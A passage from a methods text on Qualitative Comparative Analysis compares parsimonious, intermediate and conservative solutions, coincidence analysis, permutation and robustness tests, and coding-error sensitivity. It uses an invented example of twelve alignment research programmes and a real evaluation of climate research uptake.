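All four solutions fit the twelve programmes perfectly, and none of the expectations is absurd. Measuring progress could hinder adoption if it shows that a method barely works, and developers might resent outside pressure. An evaluator whose theory is that pressure helps will drop `~P` from the first recipe and may then report that cheap methods from programmes with close ties succeed with or without pressure. No programme with close ties faced pressure, so the claim that they succeed under pressure comes from the theory.

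Glaesser tested the three solutions on real data in which no truth table row was empty. The cases were 149 German pupils who began at a Hauptschule, the most basic type of secondary school, and the outcome was leaving with a higher qualification than was usual for that school. Glaesser first analysed all the rows, then repeated the analysis as if the nine rows with fewer than ten pupils were empty. In the table below, "recommended" means that the primary school had recommended a higher type of school.

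| Analysis | Recipes for a higher qualification |
|---|---|
| Full truth table | Recommended, with a well-educated parent and a parent in a high social class; or a recommended girl with a well-educated parent |
| Conservative | A recommended boy with a well-educated parent and a parent in a high class; or a recommended girl with a well-educated parent and no parent in a high class |
| Intermediate | The same as for the full truth table |
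| Parsimonious | A parent in a high class; or a recommended girl |

The intermediate solution recovered the full result exactly. The conservative solution included the lack of a high-class parent as part of a girl's route to success, which makes little sense. The parsimonious solution was too broad. In the full table, only 27 of the 46 pupils with a parent in a high class got the higher qualification, so having a high-class parent has a consistency of 0.59 as a recipe.

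This is encouraging for the intermediate solution, but Glaesser had unusually good grounds for the expectations. Research on schooling is extensive, and the full table had already shown which expectations were right. When Glaesser deliberately used implausible ones, such as that a less educated family helps, the intermediate solution changed each time and no longer matched the full result. Researchers comparing alignment programmes have far less earlier work to rely on. They can at least write down their expectations and reasons before they see the outcomes, and report what happens when they reverse each expectation.

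### The dispute over which solution to trust

Michael Baumgartner and Alrik Thiem argue that researchers should draw causal conclusions only from the parsimonious solution. Baumgartner's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency* (2021) starts from Mackie's idea of an INUS condition, which requires a cause to make a difference in at least one setting. If a condition in a recipe never makes a difference, it is not a cause. The parsimonious solution removes as many such conditions as QCA can.

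Pairs of programmes that differ in only one condition show what this means in practice:

| Condition | Adopted with it | Not adopted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Close ties | 1, 2 | 9 |
| Cheap method | 1, 2 | 7 |
| Cheap method | 3, 4 | 8 |
| Outside pressure | 5 | 9 |
| Outside pressure | 6 | 10, 11 |
| Measurable progress | No such pair | No such pair |

The twelve programmes provide some evidence that ties, low cost and pressure make a difference, but none that measurable progress does. Measurable progress stays in the recipe `M*P` only because both programmes with pressure happened to have it and the analyst did not expect it to be a hindrance.

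Ragin, Schneider, Adrian Dușa and others reply that a recipe should reliably go with the outcome, and that the parsimonious solution is often short only because it relies on assumptions nobody would defend. Dușa requires that the outcome "is guaranteed to occur" whenever the recipe is present. By that standard, `P` is a poor recipe, because no programme has had outside pressure without measurable progress.

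The two camps are partly answering different questions. Baumgartner accepts that a parsimonious recipe may be incomplete. On this reading, `P` means that pressure is part of some cause of adoption but may not be enough by itself. If `M*P` were the true cause, `P` would still be correct, though incomplete. However, a funder could easily mistake `P` for a complete recipe because the formula looks like one.

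### Testing the solutions on artificial data

Baumgartner also tested how well each solution meets the opposing camp's standard. No short recipe can guarantee an outcome in every circumstance, so he called a recipe robustly sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whenever unmeasured background causes are favourable. In his example, a working nuclear plant and an intact power line will supply a city with electricity as long as nothing else interferes, such as a strike by the plant's staff. A recipe is minimal if no condition can be removed without losing robust sufficiency. Adding "and the hydroelectric plant is running" leaves the recipe robustly sufficient but no longer minimal.

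The simulation used 1,000 randomly drawn causal structures, each with five possible causes and one outcome. For each structure, Baumgartner generated complete data and then deleted 6%, 28% or 50% of the combinations. He repeated some of the remaining cases at random to produce samples of 26 to 130 cases, and added different amounts of error. The test was favourable to the intermediate solution, because one version of it used expectations that matched the true structure exactly.

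The table shows the results for crisp sets. The first column of figures averages over all the data, while the second uses only data without errors.

| Solution | Recipes that were robustly sufficient | Recipes that were also minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-table rows, left as they are | 88% | 0% |
| Conservative | 83% | 28% |
| Intermediate, correct expectations | 63–83% | 60% |
| Parsimonious | 63% | 75% |

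Longer recipes were safer, but shorter ones more often contained only what was needed. The intermediate solution was not the best by either measure, even with perfect expectations. Errors in the data made minimal recipes much harder to find. When the data contained any error, only 20% of parsimonious recipes were both robustly sufficient and minimal, and that was still the best result.

A reviewer objected that the measure favours the parsimonious solution, which usually has fewer recipes and so a smaller number to divide by. Baumgartner replied that a solution with more recipes also has more chances to be right. That is a fair answer about accuracy, but the measure still doesn't penalise a solution for missing correct recipes. Dușa had earlier found the intermediate solution superior in his own tests, which Baumgartner considers too narrow because they used one causal structure and data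 without errors. Baumgartner's own tests set consistency thresholds mechanically, which many QCA researchers would regard as poor practice, and distributed errors at random, though real coders' errors may not be random.

The smallest samples in the simulation had more than twice as many cases as a study of twelve programmes. The invented example, with seven of its sixteen rows empty, is also close to the simulation's most incomplete data. A researcher with a dozen real programmes and some coding errors should probably expect success rates towards the bottom of Baumgartner's range, whichever solution they prefer.

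### Coincidence analysis

Coincidence analysis (CNA), a related method, reaches short recipes without filling any empty rows. While QCA starts with whole truth-table rows and removes conditions, CNA starts with single conditions and adds more only when necessary, as Baumgartner and Ambühl explain in *Causal Modeling with Multi-Value and Fuzzy-Set Coincidence Analysis*.

For the twelve programmes, with consistency and coverage thresholds of 1, the steps are:

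1. Test every single condition and its absence. Only `P` has perfect consistency.
2. Test pairs that do not contain `P`. `T*C` and `C*~M` pass.
3. Test longer combinations that contain none of these three. None passes.
4. Look for the smallest set of passing combinations that covers every success. `P + T*C` covers all six.

The result is the same as the parsimonious solution, but the analyst reaches it without assuming anything about programmes that do not exist. This weakens the complaint that the parsimonious solution depends on implausible assumptions. But it adds no evidence, and `P` is still an incomplete recipe if pressure works only together with something both programmes had.

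Starting from single conditions can also change the answer. In one of Baumgartner and Ambühl's examples, `A` and `A*B*C` both have a consistency of 0.75, but `A*B` has 0.73. If the threshold is 0.75, QCA cannot shorten `A*B*C` because it removes one condition at a time and `A*B` falls below the threshold. CNA tests `A` first and accepts it without adding other conditions.

With few cases, CNA is very sensitive to its thresholds. If the researcher lowers both from 1 to 0.8, the answer for the twelve programmes becomes:

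`C → adoption`

A cheap method has a consistency and coverage of 0.83, so CNA stops there and leaves both ties and pressure out of the result. The same change makes no difference in QCA, because QCA applies its consistency threshold to rows and every occupied row in this example is perfectly consistent.

Baumgartner and Ambühl compared the two methods on 48 kinds of artificial data, with 30 to 50 random causal structures for each kind. CNA avoided false causal claims at least as often as QCA for every kind, and much more often when the data had several flaws at once. Part of this advantage arose because CNA sometimes returned no answer, which counted as avoiding an error. When the data included every relevant factor and had no contradictions, both methods were always correct, even in some tests where most of the possible combinations had been removed.

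That guarantee assumes homogeneity, which means that unmeasured causes outside the model do not vary between cases. This is a strong assumption for a dozen research programmes. For example, if some programmes published their methods when developers were short of staff and others when developers were hiring, a difference in adoption may have nothing to do with the four conditions.

### When several solutions fit equally well

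Sometimes the evidence leaves more than one equally good solution, a situation called model ambiguity. If programmes 1 and 2 had never existed, both of these would fit the remaining ten programmes perfectly:

`P + T*C → adoption`

`P + C*~M → adoption`

Programmes 3 and 4 would then be the only successes without outside pressure. Both had ties and a cheap method, and neither had measurable progress, so the table doesn't show whether the ties or the lack of measurable progress mattered. Most people would think the ties more likely to have mattered, but that judgement comes from their expectations.

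Even the full set of twelve is ambiguous when the analyst looks for the parsimonious solution for failure:

`~T*~P + ~C*~P → no adoption`

`~T*~P + T*~C → no adoption`

The formula with `~C*~P` is the exact logical opposite of `P + T*C`. The formula with `T*~C` implies that an expensive method from a well-connected programme would fail even under outside pressure, whereas `P + T*C` implies it would succeed. A researcher who saw only the formula with `T*~C` and reported it next to `P + T*C` would make contradictory claims about the same two empty rows.

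Ambiguity also turns up in published work. Cooper and Glaesser mention a second parsimonious solution for the fishing study:

`~inconvenience + commitment*reverberation + ~commitment*future`

The widely used program fsQCA keeps only the solutions with the fewest recipes, so it does not show the alternatives. The number of alternatives can be very large. In *cna*, Baumgartner and Ambühl's guide to their software, one data set yields 416 equally good models. Slightly raising the limit on model complexity increases the number to 2,860.

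Researchers should report every solution that fits equally well, because the analysis shows only that at least one of them may be right. Publishing only one makes the result look more certain than it is. If there are only a few, the safest finding is what they share, such as `P` in both solutions for the ten programmes. If there are hundreds, the researcher has too little evidence for the number of conditions.

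### Choosing a solution for a dozen programmes

Krupnik and Koniewski (2022), in *Choosing a qualitative comparative analysis solution in multi-method impact evaluation*, suggest that evaluators decide by asking three questions:

- Do the people who commissioned the study need a single solution?
- Is it worse to include a condition that makes no difference or to leave out one that does?
- Will the causal claims rest only on patterns across cases, or also on evidence from within individual cases?

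They illustrate the choice with a stylised study of subsidies for innovative firms, in which very small firms succeed whatever their other features. For larger firms, the choice of solution depends on how the results will be used. A government that wants to split the subsidy into a few separate schemes should avoid needless distinctions, so it uses the parsimonious recipe, which requires only income from recent innovations. If it wants to be as sure as possible that subsidised firms succeed, it uses the intermediate recipe, which also requires them to be manufacturers. If the evaluators only need groups of firms for a later statistical analysis, they can use all the solutions.

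Krupnik and Koniewski expect these questions to lead evaluators away from a purely parsimonious approach in almost every evaluation, because evaluators usually prefer not to leave out a relevant condition and real data rarely satisfy the homogeneity assumption. They also treat empty truth table rows as a breach of that assumption, but Baumgartner and Ambühl's definition concerns only unmeasured causes, so empty rows do not violate it. Krupnik and Koniewski's advice still seems sound for research programmes, whose adoption surely depends on many things that nobody has coded. Whichever approach evaluators choose, Krupnik and Koniewski want them to report all the solutions, since nobody can foresee every use of the results.

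With a dozen programmes, the conservative solution is best for describing what happened, and the parsimonious solution or CNA is best for asking which conditions the comparisons show to matter. The intermediate solution is better for deciding what to support next, provided the researcher publishes the expectations behind it and lists the empty rows those expectations are used to fill.

Glaesser suggests considering which mistake would be worse. A funder who takes `P` as a complete recipe might pay for a campaign to make developers adopt a method whose progress nobody can measure, and the developers might ignore it. A funder who follows `M*P` might spend money on measurements that make no difference. It would help either funder more to find even one real programme that had outside pressure without measurable progress, and check whether a developer adopted its method, than to argue further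 about which solution is best.

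## Testing whether the recipes are fragile or due to chance

The recipes fit all twelve invented programmes, but a good fit may depend on a single programme or be due to chance. A researcher can test how much one programme matters by changing its score or leaving it out and running the analysis again. The researcher can also reassign the successes at random, many times over, and check how often the analysis gives a result that looks just as good.

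### Changing one programme at a time

The parsimonious solution for the twelve programmes is `P + T*C → adoption`, and the intermediate one is `T*C + M*P → adoption`. T stands for close ties to a developer, C for a cheap method, M for measurable progress and P for outside pressure.

Suppose the researcher learns that a developer announced it would use programme 6's method but never did. Programme 6 then becomes a failure, and the parsimonious solution changes to:

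`T*C + C*P → adoption`

If programme 6 is recoded as a failure, outside pressure is no longer enough for success by itself, and a cheap method becomes a necessary condition. The consistency of that condition rises from 0.83 to 1, because programme 6 was the only success with an expensive method. The claim that pressure can make up for an expensive method therefore depended on the coding of one outcome.

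Now suppose that programme 6 stays a success, but the researcher leaves out programme 9 because its records are too poor. The parsimonious solution becomes:

`C + P → adoption`

Programme 9 was the only failure with a cheap method. Without it, nothing in the table contradicts the idea that a cheap method is enough, and no comparison shows that ties make a difference. The intermediate solution is still `T*C + M*P`, but only because the analyst expected ties to help and so may not drop ties without evidence.

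Leaving out any other programme does not change the shortest parsimonious solution. The intermediate solution changes only if programme 6 is left out, and it then becomes `T*C + C*M*P`. Wrong outcomes affect the solutions much more than missing programmes do. The next table shows the parsimonious solution after the researcher reverses one outcome. A truth table row with one success and one failure does not count as leading to adoption.

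| Programme with reversed outcome | Parsimonious solution |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | `P + C*~M` |
| 3 or 4 | `P + T*C*M` |
| 5 | `T*C + ~C*P` |
| 6 | `T*C + C*P` |
| 7 | `P + T*M + T*C` or `P + T*M + C*~M` |
| 8 | `P + T*C + T*~M` |
| 9 | `C + P` |
| 10 or 11 | No change |
| 12 | `P + T*C + ~T*~M` |

Ten of the twelve possible errors change the solution. An error in programme 10 or 11 does not, because both are failures in the same row, and one success out of two is not enough to make that row a route to adoption. Some of the new recipes would be badly misleading. For example, if the outcome of programme 5 is wrong, the solution implies that an expensive method helps under outside pressure.

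The twelve programmes also have 48 condition scores, and errors in those can be just as serious. If programme 9's method was actually expensive, the programme moves to the same row as programmes 10 and 11, and the solution again becomes `C + P`.

### Shuffling the successes

To test for chance, the researcher assumes that adoption has nothing to do with the four conditions. The researcher keeps each programme's conditions and assigns the six successes to the twelve programmes at random. There are 924 possible assignments, few enough for a computer to check them all. The truth table has no contradictions in 92 of them, or 10%, so a table without contradictions is not very unusual even when the conditions are irrelevant.

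The same method works for a single recipe. All four programmes with the combination `T*C` succeeded, which happens in 28 of the 924 arrangements, a probability of 0.030. Both programmes with `M*P` succeeded, which happens in 210 arrangements, a probability of 0.23. By the usual 5% limit, only the record of `T*C` looks better than luck.

However, the researcher did not pick `T*C` in advance but found it by searching for combinations that worked, and a search through many combinations will usually find some that succeeded by luck. Each of the four conditions can be present, absent or left out of a combination, which makes 3^4 − 1 = 80 combinations. A strict remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which gives a new limit of 0.05/80, or about 0.0006.

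No recipe could pass that test. Even for a recipe that covered all six successes and no failures, the probability of doing so by chance would be 1/924, or about 0.001. The correction is so strict because it allows for 80 separate chances of a lucky result, while the twelve programmes offer far fewer. Seventeen of the 80 combinations occur in none of the programmes, and the other 63 pick out only 36 different groups of programmes.

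Counting the lucky results directly is fairer. Some combination covers all six successes and no failures in only 5 of the 924 arrangements (0.5%), so a recipe with that record would be good evidence after all. The evidence for `T*C` is weaker. At least one combination has four or more programmes and a perfect record in 163 arrangements (18%), so a recipe as good as `T*C` would turn up by luck about one time in six.

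In *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Braumoeller (2015) adapted this kind of shuffling, called a permutation test, to QCA and adjusted it for the number of combinations tested. A false positive is a recipe that appears in the results even though its conditions are unrelated to the outcome. When Braumoeller re-examined a study of why some protest movements succeeded in the Arab Spring, he found that even very strong results could plausibly have arisen by chance.

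Braumoeller also wrote software for these tests, *QCAfalsePositive*, which uses simple binomial tests for crisp sets and a shuffling command, *fsQCApermTest*, for fuzzy sets. According to the command's documentation, the number of combinations will generally equal the number of rows in the truth table. The default adjustment is Holm's, which is as strict as Bonferroni's for the best result and milder for the others. With 16 rows instead of 80 combinations, the p-value limit for the best result is about 0.003. A recipe that covered all six successes and no failures would pass, but `T*C` would still fail.

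Whether to count rows or combinations is debatable, because the analyst checks the consistency of rows but readers draw their conclusions from the recipes. Directly counting the results that arise by chance avoids this question, and a computer can do it almost instantly for twelve programmes.

### Would random data have given a result at all?

In a simpler test, Gibson and Vann's software creates random data with the same number of cases as the real study and the same share of cases with each condition and with the outcome. It then applies the researcher's settings and records how often any recipe appears.

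Gibson and Vann tried this on 67 Florida counties, 19 of which had held a rally of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. They used five conditions, including a large share of college graduates and low unemployment. The first analysis required a consistency of at least 0.85 and at least one county per row. It gave three recipes, all with a consistency of 1, but about 94% of 2,000 random data sets also gave at least one recipe.

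When Gibson and Vann required a consistency of 0.90 and three counties per row, only one recipe remained. It covered 32% of the outcome, and random data now gave a result only about 6% of the time. They describe this recipe as significant at the 0.01 level, but 6% is above even the usual 5% limit.

Gibson and Vann's large simulation with random data, described earlier, also shows why one consistency requirement does not suit every study. Raising the requirement from 0.5 to 1 cut the predicted chance of a spurious recipe from about 50% to 20% when each case had a 10% chance of the outcome, but it did not help when each case had a 90% chance. The odds of a spurious recipe were also 56% lower for the conservative solution than for the parsimonious one.

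The result from the twelve programmes fails this kind of test, because every one of the 924 arrangements produces a recipe when the researcher shuffles only the successes. Six programmes are alone in their rows, and a success in any of those rows produces a recipe. If all six fail, the successes fill the other three rows, which have two programmes each, and those rows produce recipes instead. Even if a row must contain two programmes to count, 59% of the arrangements still produce a recipe.

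This test is less useful for a dozen cases than the shuffle described earlier. It shows how often random data produce a recipe, but not how often they produce one as good as the researcher's. Gibson and Vann also draw every condition independently, which breaks up features that usually go together, whereas shuffling only the outcome keeps them together.

### Real recipes that the tests would miss

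Strict tests reduce false positives, but they also reject recipes that work. A test's power is the chance that it detects a real relationship. *Power and False Negatives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Rohlfing 2018) applies this idea to Braumoeller's tests. Rohlfing's R package, *qcapower* (2026), uses shuffling to estimate the power for a given recipe. It can also estimate how many cases a study needs, once the researcher states how consistent the recipe would be if it worked and if it did not.

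The invented programmes show how low power can be with twelve cases. Suppose close ties and a cheap method together lead to adoption 80% of the time. The chance that all four programmes with this recipe succeed is 0.8^4, or 41%. If only three succeed, the recipe fails the test even before any correction for multiple combinations, because three or more successes out of four occur in 27% of the shuffles. The test would therefore miss this useful recipe more than half the time.

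The test has zero power for a recipe with only three programmes. When six of the twelve programmes succeeded, the probability of three successes out of three by chance is 0.09, so even a perfect record would not pass. `M*P` has only two programmes and could not have passed either, so its failure is not evidence that outside pressure is useless.

### How coding errors changed a published result

Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, tested how easily errors change the result of a real study. The data covered 16 rich democracies, and the outcome was a generous welfare state. The conditions were a strong left-wing party, strong unions, a corporatist industrial system and a socially homogeneous population. Under the conservative approach, the original solution was:

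`party*unions*corporatist + unions*corporatist*homogeneous → generous welfare state`

Hug left out each country in turn, and each pair of countries. In a second set of tests, Hug kept all 16 countries but reversed the outcome for each country in turn, and then for each pair.

| Change to the data | Number of tests | Original solution kept |
|---|---|---|
| One country left out | 16 | 14 (88%) |
| Two countries left out | 120 | 91 (76%) |
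| One outcome reversed | 16 | 12 (75%) |
| Two outcomes reversed | 120 | 21 (18%) |

Hug writes that the original solution survived two errors in slightly less than 40% of the tests. But this figure seems to come from 45 tests that gave a different solution. The original solution appears in only 21 tests.

The figure also depends on whether the row containing Austria, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden still counts when one of the five has the wrong outcome, which lowers the row's consistency to 0.8. Thiem, Spöhel and Duşa (2016), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, calculated that if the required consistency is 0.75, so that the row still counts, the original solution survives two errors in 56 of the 120 tests, or 47%. Hug's result for one error matches this threshold. If every row had to be perfectly consistent, the solution would survive one error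 in only 7 of the 16 tests.

Under the tolerant rule, the outcomes of Ireland, Belgium, Japan and New Zealand matter most. Each country is alone in its row, so no other country can outweigh an error in its outcome.

The data in Hug's paper on coding errors also illustrate the danger. Thiem and colleagues report that Hug miscoded two of the 16 outcomes, those for Germany and the Netherlands, when copying the data from an earlier study.

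### Giving every case its own chance of error

Thiem and colleagues object that tests like Hug's assume a fixed number of errors. In practice, a mistake about one country usually doesn't affect the chance of a mistake about another. They therefore give each outcome the same independent chance of being wrong, *p*, and calculate the probability that the solution stays exactly the same. This requires no simulation, because the solution stays the same only if the same truth-table rows still lead to the outcome.

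For the twelve programmes, the outcomes of programmes 1 to 9 and 12 must all be right. Programmes 10 and 11 must not both be wrong. The probability that the solution survives is:

`(1 − p)^10 × (1 − p^2)`

| Chance that each outcome is wrong | Chance that the solution stays the same |
|---|---|
| 2% | 82% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 10% |

These figures apply to all three types of solution, because any change in the rows that lead to adoption changes all three. They cover only errors in the outcome, so the true chances of survival are lower. For Hug's 16 countries, the solution has a 58% chance of surviving a 10% error rate when the required consistency is between 0.75 and 0.80.

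An error rate of 10% is realistic. Hug cites a survey in which about 10% of respondents gave wrong answers about whether they had changed jobs, and studies of civil war and protest in which up to 20% of outcomes were misclassified. It is probably at least as hard to establish whether a company uses a particular safety method in training its models.

Missing data do less harm than wrong data. In Thiem and colleagues' calculations for the 16 countries, five wrong outcomes reduced the chance of keeping the solution to below 5%, while it took twelve missing countries to do the same. A researcher who cannot find out whether a developer adopted a method may therefore do better to leave the programme out than to guess, although the loss of programme 9 shows that this can also do harm.

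### Looking for a cause that is already known

Tests on real data show whether a solution is stable but not whether it is right, because nobody knows the true causes. In *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Arel-Bundock (2022) avoided this problem by first inventing a true explanation with four yes-or-no conditions. Arel-Bundock used it to generate hundreds of thousands of data sets of 20 to 300 cases, added as many as three cases that contradicted it, and then compared the parsimonious solution with the invented explanation.

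Researchers face what Arel-Bundock calls a double bind, because small data sets leave out too many combinations and large ones are likely to contain errors. Even without errors, the analysis was unlikely to recover the full explanation from fewer than about 70 cases. When some combinations were more common than others, as they usually are, it typically needed more than 300. Half of the 199 published QCA articles Arel-Bundock surveyed had fewer than 63 cases, and a quarter had fewer than 25.

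When the required consistency was set at 0.75 to allow for some error, about 30% of the causal claims in the solution were false with 20 good cases and one bad one, and about 60% were false with three bad cases. When it was set at 1, one bad case among 300 was enough to make about 38% of the claims false.

When the analysis returned several equally good solutions, Arel-Bundock scored the best one, which was generous because a researcher would not know which one that was. A study of twelve programmes is smaller than any in the simulation, so researchers should not expect it to find the whole explanation, even with perfect coding.

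### Partly correct explanations

Arel-Bundock broke each solution into all the simpler formulas it contains and counted how many of them the true explanation also contains, so a solution did not count as wrong merely because it was incomplete.

Baumgartner and Falk (2024), in *Quantifying the quality of configurational causal models*, argue that this method tends to count the same mistake several times. In one of their examples, a formula with a single mistake scores 0.86 for correctness. Adding a true condition lowers the score to 0.80, and adding another lowers it to 0.77, although the formula still contains only one mistake. The score falls because each added condition creates additional, simpler formulas, many of which repeat the mistake.

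Baumgartner and Falk instead list the claims a formula makes about which conditions matter, which work together, which belong to alternative routes and in what order causes follow one another. Correctness is the share of these claims that are true, and completeness is the share of the true explanation that the formula contains. On their measure, the three formulas score 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95, so adding true information no longer lowers the score.

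Their method separates the two changes to the invented example described earlier. Suppose that `P + T*C` is the true explanation.

| Solution | How it arose | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| `C + P` | Programme 9 left out | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| `T*C + C*P` | Programme 6 recoded | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Leaving out programme 9 removes the finding that ties matter, but the remaining findings are true. Recoding programme 6 adds the false claim that pressure works only with a cheap method, though it keeps all the true findings.

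Hug's results also look less alarming when judged this way. If the original solution was true, leaving out a single country never produced a false claim, because the new solution always consisted of one or both of the original two recipes. Leaving out two countries produced a false claim in one test out of 120. Reversing one outcome did so in two tests out of 16, by adding a new recipe based on Japan or New Zealand alone.

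The criticism probably means that some of Arel-Bundock's percentages are too high, but the underlying problem remains. Arel-Bundock also measured how well the solutions predicted the outcome for each combination of conditions, a measure that does not involve counting claims. Outside large and diverse data sets, a single bad case increased the prediction error by at least half.

The right weight for each score depends on the purpose of the study. Baumgartner and Falk combine the two scores with an adjustable weight and do not say which should matter more. In the dispute over solution types, defenders of the parsimonious solution tend to care more about correctness, while their opponents tend to care more about completeness.

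### The objection that simulations know nothing about the cases

Ragin and the social scientist Wendy Olsen have objected that simulations leave out the researcher's knowledge of the cases, which is central to QCA. Someone who knows the cases well might notice an odd result, check the evidence and correct the mistake, which a computer working through artificial data cannot do.

*Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Rohlfing 2015) disputes this argument. Simulations often test whether QCA can identify irrelevant conditions. If researchers could already do so from their knowledge of the cases, they would not need a truth table. Rohlfing adds that rerunning an analysis with a different threshold is itself a simulation, so anyone who rejects all simulations would also have to reject ordinary robustness checks.

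Rohlfing argues that a simulation using one artificial data set shows nothing about QCA in general, because the data may or may not happen to suit the method. Testing the method in general requires large numbers of data sets. By this standard, Hug's percentages mainly describe one set of 16 countries, although Hug reports similar results for a second study. Rohlfing also criticises Krogslund and colleagues for their unrealistically low consistency requirements, and concludes that the three studies they tested were more robust than they reported.

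Rohlfing's reply answers a complete rejection of simulations, but the objection is still partly right, because a researcher may know too little to say which conditions are irrelevant but still know enough to catch a wrong outcome. For the twelve programmes, reducing the error rate from 10% to 2% would raise the chance of keeping the right solution from 35% to 82%. Few other improvements to such a small study would help as much. Hug accepts that close study of the cases can reduce errors but doubts that it can remove them all.

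Hug considers QCA suitable for testing a theory that already states which combinations should lead to the outcome, provided the data are free of errors, but considers the results much less trustworthy when researchers use QCA to discover the combinations. Stating a recipe in advance would also help with the problem of chance. If the researcher had predicted `T*C` before seeing the outcomes, the relevant probability would be 3.0% rather than 18%.

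### A checking routine for a dozen cases

Oana and Schneider (2024), in *A Robustness Test Protocol for Applied QCA*, recommend testing the thresholds for set membership, the minimum consistency and the minimum number of cases per row. For each, the researcher finds the sensitivity range, which is the range of values over which the solution stays the same. For example, if the two programmes nearest to a staffing threshold have 12 and 18 researchers, any threshold from 13 to 18 gives the same scores and therefore the same solution.

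A wide sensitivity range can be misleading in a small study. The solution for the twelve programmes is the same for any minimum consistency above 0, mostly because so few of them share a row. However, raising the minimum number of programmes per row from one to two removes six of the twelve from the analysis, and the parsimonious solution could then be either `T` or `C`.

Oana and Schneider also compare the original solution with plausible alternatives and call the part they all share the robust core. Suppose the recoding of programme 6 and the omission of programme 9 are both plausible. The original parsimonious solution and the two alternatives then agree only on programmes that combine a cheap method with either ties or outside pressure. Programmes 1 to 5 belong to this core, but programme 6 does not, so Oana and Schneider would call it "shaky".

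Their protocol suits a dozen programmes well, but it needs some additions, because in such a small study single cases and luck matter more than small changes in thresholds. A full check could go as follows:

1. Before the analysis, mark every score that a reasonable person might dispute, for the outcome as well as the conditions. Afterwards, change each of these scores in turn, and then change them in combination.
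2. Leave out each programme in turn. Record which recipes change and whether any condition becomes necessary or stops being so.
3. Move each threshold through all the values that the evidence could support, and vary the minimum consistency and the minimum number of programmes per row.
4. Shuffle the outcome through all possible arrangements. Count how often the truth table has no contradictions and how often any combination does as well as the best recipe.
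5. Publish all the solutions from these checks, including the unwelcome ones, with the scores and thresholds that produced them.

Software can do most of the repetitive work. The R package *qcaERT* (2026) has separate tests for changing the set-membership thresholds, the minimum consistency and the minimum cases per row, and for leaving out single cases. It can also combine several changes in one test. The researcher still has to decide which scores are doubtful, and should do so before seeing which of them matter.

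A list of the programmes that changed the result is more useful than a single figure, such as the share of checks in which the solution stayed the same, because the list shows where more evidence is needed. The share also depends heavily on how many harmless changes the researcher included. In the invented example, the researcher should first check whether a developer used programme 6's method, and whether programme 9's method was both cheap and unsuccessful.

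## What evaluators found when they applied it to research projects

The study closest to a comparison of research programmes comes from climate policy. The Climate and Development Knowledge Network (CDKN), funded by the British and Dutch governments, commissioned research to help developing countries deal with climate change. Policymakers used only some of this research. Scholz, Kirbyshire and Simister (2016), in *Shedding light on causal recipes for development research uptake*, looked for the combinations of conditions that explained why.

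### Twenty climate research projects

CDKN had complete information on only 20 of its roughly 50 finished projects. The evaluators worked with CDKN's research staff to shortlist 13 conditions they expected to help. They scored each project 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1 on every condition and on the outcome, which they called uptake.

Scholz and colleagues then converted these scores to yes or no. For most conditions, a project needed at least 0.66 to count as a yes. For uptake, it needed only 0.33, which it could get if its research was still informing work that might one day change a policy. They set this low bar because policy rarely changes within two or three years. By this standard, ten projects succeeded and ten failed.

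Before running the analysis, the evaluators dropped two conditions, how stable the country was and how receptive its political system was, because they behaved "contrary to logic". Only three of the ten projects in stable countries succeeded, compared with seven of the ten in less stable ones. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so it may not reflect a real effect. Even so, dropping conditions because they contradict the theory makes the theory look better supported than it is.

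The evaluators first analysed the eleven conditions other than credibility, then narrowed them to eight, and the final solution uses six. They added credibility to every recipe afterwards because a separate test had found it in all ten successes.

| Recipe for uptake | Projects | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| `credibility*communication*engagement*demand*influence` | 8 | 0.8 |
| `credibility*alignment*~gap` | 1 | 0.1 |
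| `credibility*communication*gap*~influence` | 1 | 0.1 |

The conditions have these meanings:

- *credibility*: the researchers published in peer-reviewed journals or respected policy outlets, or at least submitted work to them.
- *communication*: the results came with clear messages for policymakers.
- *engagement*: policymakers took an active part in the project.
- *demand*: identifiable policymakers wanted the research.
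- *influence*: the research affected wider debates.
- *gap*: the proposal addressed a gap in knowledge that mattered for policy in that country.
- *alignment*: the researchers worked closely with the rest of CDKN during the project.

The overall solution has a consistency and coverage of 1.0, so it fits all 20 projects. One of the eight projects in the largest group studied heat waves in Ahmedabad, India. The researchers showed the city government how many people had probably died in a severe 2010 heat wave. The city then joined the project as a partner, adopted a heat plan and set aside $100,000 for the first measures.

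The recipe with `~gap` describes a single project, on climate investments in coastal areas of four countries. Scholz and colleagues' conservative solution shows that this project also lacked demand, engagement, influence and targeted communication. They suggest that its lack of policy focus may have contributed to its success, but there is a more mundane explanation for `~gap`. Three failed projects were also closely aligned with CDKN's work, and all three addressed a policy gap, so the analysis needed `~gap` to separate the coastal project from them. Something outside the table probably explains why people used the coastal project's results.

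### Credibility, communication and luck

Scholz and colleagues call credibility the "gatekeeper" for uptake. It was present in all ten successes, but also in seven of the ten failures. Only three projects lacked it, and if credibility made no difference, there would still be about an 11% chance that all three were failures. The finding also depends on a generous definition of credibility. The coastal project counted as credible because its researchers had submitted a journal article, although the article does not seem to have been published. If the rule had required publication, the consistency of credibility would have been at most 0.9.

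The evidence for communication is better, although the pattern is less consistent. Nine of the twelve projects with good communication succeeded, compared with one of the eight without it. If communication were irrelevant, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 1% of the time. However, the evaluators tested 13 conditions, so even this result is not conclusive.

All eight projects that fit the main recipe succeeded. If the evaluators had tested only that recipe, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 0.0004, but they found it by searching. Eleven conditions, each present, absent or omitted, allow about 177,000 combinations. They also make 2,048 possible rows in the truth table, of which 20 projects can fill at most 1%. With that many rows, coin tosses would produce a table without contradictions about 95% of the time. The final six conditions satisfy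 Rihoux's looser rule of three cases per condition, but the evaluators chose them after seeing which conditions appeared in the recipes.

Luck is probably not the main problem with this recipe, because very few of the 177,000 combinations describe as many as eight of 20 projects. If each condition were present in half of the projects, independently of the others, only about 44 combinations would do so, and the chance that any of them had a perfect record would be less than 2%. Real conditions cluster, and the evaluators also adjusted thresholds as they worked, so the true chance could be higher. The shuffling test would settle much of this, but it requires the individual scores, which the paper does not include.

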